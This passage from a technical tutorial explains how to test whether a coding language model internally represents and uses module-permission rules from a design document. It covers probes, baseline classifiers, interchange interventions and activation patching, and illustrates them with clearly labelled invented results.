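A probe for document structure should be trained and tested with the same coding request in the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes that detect whether a statement is true, using prompts that contain only the statement and prompts that also ask the model to judge it. The paper reports that adding this instruction changes the directions the probes learn in the hidden states. So a probe trained on documents alone might fail once the prompt asks for code.

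The wording needs even more care, because hidden states can contain information about phrasing that a probe mistakes for something else. Heo and colleagues (2024), for example, linked an internal signal of whether a model would follow an instruction to how the prompt was phrased. One safeguard is to express different permissions with exactly the same words:

| Sentence | Module that may write |
|---|---|
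| Amber writes to the database, and birch reads from it. | Amber |
| Birch reads from the database, and amber writes to it. | Amber |
| Birch writes to the database, and amber reads from it. | Birch |
| Amber reads from the database, and birch writes to it. | Birch |

Neither counting words nor checking which module comes first can distinguish these sentences. A probe could still rely on the nearest name before "writes", so the test documents should include other constructions, such as "Amber leaves all database writes to birch."

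The test documents should also use new module names and layouts. If the training documents have a heading for each module, the test documents could use tables or put all the rules in one section. Changing the layout guards against a probe that detects only format, the mistake described in the title of a 2026 paper on language models' hidden states, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. New names prevent the probe from succeeding by memorising names, the problem a control task measures.

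The same test documents should go to several simpler classifiers:

- A word-overlap baseline sees which words the two passages share. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a related check, comparing its probes with classifiers that see only the prompt's words or its length.
- A position baseline knows how far apart the passages are, which comes first and whether they share a heading.
- An input-embedding baseline sees the tokens' initial representations, before any layer has mixed in context.

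Here are invented results for two models, where guessing would be right half the time:

| What the classifier reads (invented accuracy) | Ordinary booking documents | New names, random permissions | New layouts and wording too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 76% | 53% | 50% |
| Position | 70% | 66% | 51% |
| Input embeddings | 80% | 54% | 50% |
| Hidden states of model A | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| Hidden states of model B | 96% | 69% | 52% |

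The two models look equally good on ordinary documents, but when names, position and wording no longer help, the permissions can be read only from model A's hidden states. Model B's probe does little better than the position baseline on new names and no better than guessing on new layouts.

A final check is to edit each test document in two ways, once by changing a rule and once by changing only the wording. The probe's output should change only when the rule changes.

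### What would a positive or a null result mean?

A positive result would mean that the hidden states contain the relation in a form that carries over to new names and layouts. This would be good evidence that the model had processed more than the document's surface features. It would not show whether that information affects the code, but the experimenter can begin to find out by running the sensitivity test on the same documents.

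| Probe result | Code changes with the rule | Code doesn't change with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permission is readable | The model may be using this information, but changing the hidden state is necessary to confirm it | The information is present, but the model doesn't use it or gives priority to convention |
| Permission isn't readable | The probe missed whatever the model used | The model may never have worked out who has permission |

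A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one because the probe may have used the wrong token or layer, or the information may take a form that a linear calculation can't extract. The model could also retrieve a permission rule from the document through attention only when it's about to write code that saves a record, instead of storing every permission in advance.

Some of these explanations can be tested. The experimenter can probe every layer at the point where the model chooses between writing to the database and calling another module, and can try a small nonlinear probe, with a control task to measure how much the probe can memorise. If the same probe can't detect an easier relation in the same hidden states, such as whether the rule mentions the module at all, the method has probably failed.

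The test also needs enough documents. With 400 independent test cases, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a null result would mean the probe's true accuracy is probably no higher than about 55%. With 50 cases, the standard error would be about 7 points, and a probe that identifies the permission correctly 60% of the time might easily be indistinguishable from chance.

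## Does the structure found inside a model drive the code it writes?

Neither attention weights nor probes can show whether a model uses a rule when it writes code. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and observe what the model then writes.

Even careful probing does not show that the structure found inside a model drives the code it writes. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Five pairs of grids preceded each program as its specification, showing the world before and after the program ran. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new specifications. The training text never showed the grids in between, but while the model wrote a program, probes could partly read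 the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The strongest probe averaged 82.3% across the three.

The probe might have computed these facts itself from a record of the instructions so far. To check, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, recalculated where the robot would have been, and trained new probes on the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only a record of the instructions, the new probes should have been as accurate as the original. Instead, accuracy fell to 80.6% when "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, and to 76.1% when all five instructions changed meaning.

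Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but it changes what the probe has to predict, not the model itself. It supports the claim that the model tracks the robot, but not the claim that this tracking guides the next instruction. They also mention earlier work on the board game Othello in which researchers did change the model's internal state. They edited the board position represented inside the model, and it then produced moves consistent with the edited board.

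### Swapping part of a hidden state

An interchange intervention edits a model's hidden state using values from another run of the same model. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare it to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies one variable from the second run into the first, and resumes the first run. If the first run now gives the second run's output, that variable controls the output.

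For the booking service, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the document after the rule edit (the source) and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. Run it on the original document (the base) up to the same token and layer.
3. Replace part of the base's hidden state with the same part from the source.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and observe what the model writes.

A language model has no named variables, and a fact such as a permission may be spread over thousands of numbers. The "part" is therefore one or more directions in the hidden state:

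```
new state = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

R = the directions to replace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others
```

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the permission lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0):

| | Hidden state | Reading along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 1, 5) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 |
| Source | (1, 8, 3) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7 |
| Base after the swap | (5, 5, 5) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 |

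The two readings differ by 5, so the swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), or (3, 4, 0), to the base. The new state has the source's reading along that direction and keeps the base's values in every perpendicular direction. If the direction holds the permission, the model should now let payments write to the database and treat the rest of the document as before.

Researchers rarely know the right directions in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns them. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R until the swaps produce the intended outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs that produce the intended output.

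Suppose a test uses 200 pairs of documents. In 100 pairs, the two documents allow different modules to write to the database, so the write should move. In the other 100, they allow the same module, so the write should stay. If the write moves in 80 of the first group and stays in 95 of the second, the accuracy is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. But a swap that did nothing would still score 50%, because the write would stay in every pair, which is correct for the second group. Reporting accuracy separately for each group avoids this problem.

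### How models attach a fact to a name

"Only payments writes to the database" attaches a permission to one of several modules. Researchers call this "binding" and have used interventions to study it in much simpler texts.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models where two people live, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They propose that the model marks Alice and France with one internal label and Bob and Thailand with another, then answers by matching labels. To test this, they estimated the average difference between the two labels and used it to swap them.

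| Labels exchanged (30-billion-parameter LLaMA) | Accuracy on the two questions |
|---|---|
| None | 99%, 100% |
| Countries only | 0%, 3% |
| People only | 0%, 1% |
| Both | 97%, 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same size | 97%, 100% |

The most convincing result is that exchanging both sets of labels restored the right answers. If exchanging one set had merely damaged the hidden states, exchanging the other as well should have made the answers worse.

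The labels also transferred between tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, labels taken from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random vectors. The effects were more reliable in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where models used a different mechanism, so these labels aren't the only way a model can bind facts.

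Longer lists are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They designed pairs of texts so that each possible mechanism would give a different answer. A small pair looks like this:

- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

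They copied the last token's hidden state from the source to the base, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied state specifies | Answer from the base list |
|---|---|
| Second place in the list | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale |
| The source's answer, through a direct pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tea |

In lists of 20 groups, place in the list almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Names and direct pointers explained some of the others, and many of the rest came from groups close to the indicated place. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using place alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

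The lookup by name, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "lexical", retrieves what the text says about Ann, just as a model that follows the design must retrieve what the document says about payments. Despite its label, it differs from the word-matching that would lead a model to misread a design document. Relying on position is riskier. In a document with twenty modules, a model that tracks only approximate position might give a permission to the module listed next to the right one. Long documents could make this worse, since filler text between the groups weakened the lookup by name and made the position information even less precise for the earlier groups.

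*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) applies the method to a task closer to code. It changes the number at the start of a chain of variable assignments and traces how that number reaches the output. The model learned to follow these chains and ignore irrelevant assignments. This resembles following a dependency through a design, although each step in the program is explicit and has only one meaning.

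### Interventions on a model's judgement of code

Campos and colleagues applied interchange interventions to models judging code rather than writing it. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote solutions to programming problems and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each solution was correct. They did this poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 74%.

The researchers learned six directions that controlled the verdict, then checked whether those directions could also predict when the verdict was right. They used programs in Python, C++ and Java, training each predictor on one language and testing it on others. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

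| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe on the whole hidden state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the six directions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Swapping the six directions into 16 other judgements | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

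For Qwen, the six directions transferred across languages better than the whole hidden state did. Random sets of six directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so having fewer numbers to read doesn't explain the result. For gpt-oss, neither method based on the directions did significantly better than the best alternative.

Changing the benchmark reduced the predictors' accuracy more. Qwen's predictors did no better than guessing when moved from LiveCodeBench's competition problems to BigCodeBench's practical tasks. When moved from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the methods based on the six directions scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as plain confidence. They also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

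High interchange intervention accuracy did not reliably indicate that the directions were useful. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time, but the same directions were no better than random directions at predicting whether a verdict was right. They might hold little more than the decision to say "Yes" or "No", which would control the answer regardless of how the model reached it. An experiment on the booking service could similarly find directions that control whether the next word is `db` without finding the permission behind that choice.

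### Patching a two-layer model

The layer also matters. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models on artificial texts in which an explanation came before a claim. Some of the models had extra training that made the right claim easy to read from the hidden states of the explanation. The researchers then copied those hidden states between texts with different claims. (Researchers call copying whole hidden states between runs activation patching.)

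| Training | Claim follows the copied states, after the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 0% |
| With the extra training, three versions | 73–89% | 0% |

The zeros occur because only attention carries information from one token to another, and no attention remains after the last layer. Anything copied into the explanation at that point can't reach the token that predicts the claim. In a large model, too, a swap on the document's tokens must happen before the layers that pass the information on if it is to have an effect.

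The experiment provides little other evidence about large models, because the network had two layers and hidden states of 64 numbers, and the researchers tested each version on 64 pairs of texts. The high figures also come from models trained to store the answer in the explanation. The model with ordinary training is the better comparison for a coding model. It stated the right claim every time in normal use, but the copied states usually didn't change which claim it stated, so it must have relied mainly on something other than the explanation.

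### A full test on the booking service

There appears to be no published test of this kind on a design document, but the methods above can be combined into one.

The experimenter can repeat the module names at the end of the document, as in the probing test, and swap their hidden states in the middle layers. The model computes those states once and every later token can draw on them, so the swap can influence the whole program. Copying the hidden state of "payments" from the edited rule in an early layer would amount to retyping the word. Copying the hidden state of the last token of the unfinished code in a late layer might transfer only the choice of the next word.

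The test then has four steps:

1. Write several hundred pairs of documents with random module names and responsibilities. The two documents in a pair differ in one word of the rule, which names the module that may write to the database.
2. On half of the pairs, choose a layer and learn the directions. To save time, have the model write only the next token at two points: where payments records a charge and where orders saves a booking.
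3. On the other half, swap only those directions and let the model write the whole program.
4. Find every database write and note which module contains it.

After the swap, payments should start writing to the database and orders should stop. Checking both points in the code distinguishes this result from the effect of a state that merely makes `db` more likely, which would increase the writes in both.

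*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) scores interventions on completeness, how often the intended property changes, and selectivity, how often unrelated properties stay the same. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, so a high score requires both to be high. In the booking service, completeness is the share of programs where only payments writes. Selectivity should cover behaviour that the rule doesn't affect, such as the card fee and the text of the confirmation. It can't require every other line to stay the same, because orders now has to hand its bookings to payments.

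Here are invented results:

| What the experimenter copies into the original document's run | Only payments writes | Unrelated behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 96% |
| The learned directions, from the document with the edited rule | 71% | 93% |
| Random directions, with a change of the same size | 2% | 95% |
| The learned directions, from a document where a different rule changed | 3% | 95% |
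| The learned directions, from a document with a decoy about payments | 4% | 95% |

Unrelated behaviour changes in 4% of programs even when nothing is copied, because runs vary. The swap scores 71% for completeness and 93% for selectivity, and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.81.

Measuring completeness also requires comparing the swap's effect with the effect of editing the document itself. If the edited document gives 88%, the sensitivity score is 0.86, and the swap accounts for 0.69 of that 0.86, or about four fifths. The rest may lie in directions or tokens that the swap did not change.

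Random directions are an easy control to pass because most of them probably have no effect. The unrelated rule is a stricter control. The experimenter could take the state from a document that sends confirmations by text message instead of email, which should not move the database writes. The decoy, adapted from the one in the attention test, is the sentence "The database team writes only to payments about outages." The document containing it keeps the original rule, so if its state moved the writes, the directions would encode an association between words rather than the rule.

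Renamed modules can show what the permission is attached to. The following pair copies the design of Gur-Arieh and colleagues:

| Place in the list | Base document (only amber may write) | Source document (only cedar may write) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amber accepts bookings | Amber accepts bookings |
| 2 | Birch charges cards | Cedar gives refunds |
| 3 | Cedar sends confirmations | Birch charges cards |
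| 4 | Dogwood gives refunds | Dogwood sends confirmations |

If the copied state identifies the permitted module by name, the writes should move to cedar. If it identifies the module by position, they should move to birch, and if by responsibility, to dogwood. If the state has no effect, they should stay in amber. Any of the three ways of identifying the module could let a model follow the rule in an ordinary document, but each would fail under different edits. A model that relied on position would be the most likely to make mistakes in a long list of modules.

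### When the swap misleads

A swap combines parts of two runs, so it may create a state that the model never produces by itself. In one version of Ananthula and Kumarappan's small model, one swapped pair in 64 produced a claim that matched neither text. A large model might write broken or generic code in such a state. The experimenter should count those programs separately, and should also swap states between documents that share the same rule but differ elsewhere, which shouldn't move the writes.

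Campos and colleagues raise the related objection that a swap can act through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Runs without a swap can help answer it. The reading along the learned directions will vary with the wording across many documents that contain the same rule. If the model normally uses these directions, it should break the rule more often when the reading is weak.

A swap can also fail even though the model uses the rule. The original sentence is still in the document, so the model can attend to it directly while writing each module, even after the experimenter changes the list of names. This redundant route would hide the swap's effect. One remedy is to block attention from the code to the rule's own tokens, so that the information has to come through the list. If the swap works only when the direct route is blocked, the model probably has both routes and relies more on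 the direct one. Swapping the rule's tokens and the list together would test both routes at once, but it is closer to simply editing the document.

Effects confined to one token are the easiest to mistake for evidence of structure. Khorasani and colleagues' method pushes a hidden state in the direction that favours one next word over another, such as "run" over "runs". In the last layer, that direction is the difference between the two words' output weights. A large enough push will change the choice whether or not the model had stored that the subject is plural, so the method is useful for controlling a model but gives weak evidence of what the model would have relied on without the push.

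Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a swap copies the answer itself by changing the source text so that Ann loved cod, which the base text didn't mention. When they copied the state just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer, the model didn't answer "cod", which suggests that the state held a pointer with nothing in the base text to point to. When they copied the state one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then the state contained the word.

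In the booking version, the source document would give permission to a module called ledger, which isn't in the original document. If the program starts to call ledger, the swap has copied a word, and the experimenter should try an earlier layer.

### Written plans and repeated reading

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the code, and coding agents often keep a plan in a file. Once a plan includes a statement that payments will save all the records, the model can write the code from that statement instead of from the design document. A swap at the document's tokens may then not change the code, even if the document determined the plan.

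Campos and colleagues avoided this complication by making gpt-oss answer without reasoning. When they let it reason on a sample of 498 programs, it typically wrote about 1,100 tokens first, and its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%. Their interventions therefore tested the model in a mode where it performs somewhat worse, and its normal verdicts may depend on reasoning text that the swaps did not alter.

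Reading a model's plan isn't enough to find out what its code depends on, because a model can contain correct information and still write an incorrect explanation. In a code experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, a model correctly labelled a sorting program's running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its written explanation described adding up a list in a single pass. In their main code experiment, a classifier could read the correct labels from the models' hidden states with 98.6% accuracy on average. The researchers had deliberately trained the models on mismatched explanations, so these results don't show how often an ordinary model's plan is misleading.

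The experimenter therefore has to edit the plan as well as the document. The model first writes a plan from each version of the document, and the experimenter then combines each plan with each document. These results are invented:

| Module that may write, according to the document | According to the plan | Programs where only payments writes |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Orders | 2% |
| Payments | Payments | 90% |
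| Orders | Payments | 81% |
| Payments | Orders | 14% |

This model takes the rule mainly from its plan. To look for structure, the experimenter should therefore swap the document's states before the model writes the plan and check whether the plan changes. If the code had followed the document in the last two rows, the plan would have been closer to a commentary. Programs that include a note saying the plan and the document disagree should again be counted separately.

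An edited plan has to be consistent. If a plan for the edited rule includes the step "orders sends each booking to payments", changing only the sentence about permission would give the model two conflicting instructions.

Agents add another difficulty because they can reopen the design document. Each time they do, the model computes new hidden states from the unaltered text, and the swap is lost. The experimenter can repeat the swap at every reading or remove the file after the first one, though removing it also makes the task harder. The agent's notes and any summary of the session can also contain the rule, so they need the same edits as the plan.

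Once the payments module contains a working database write, the agent can copy that code into the next module without consulting any rule. The first write in each program is therefore better evidence of whether the agent uses a rule than later writes are.
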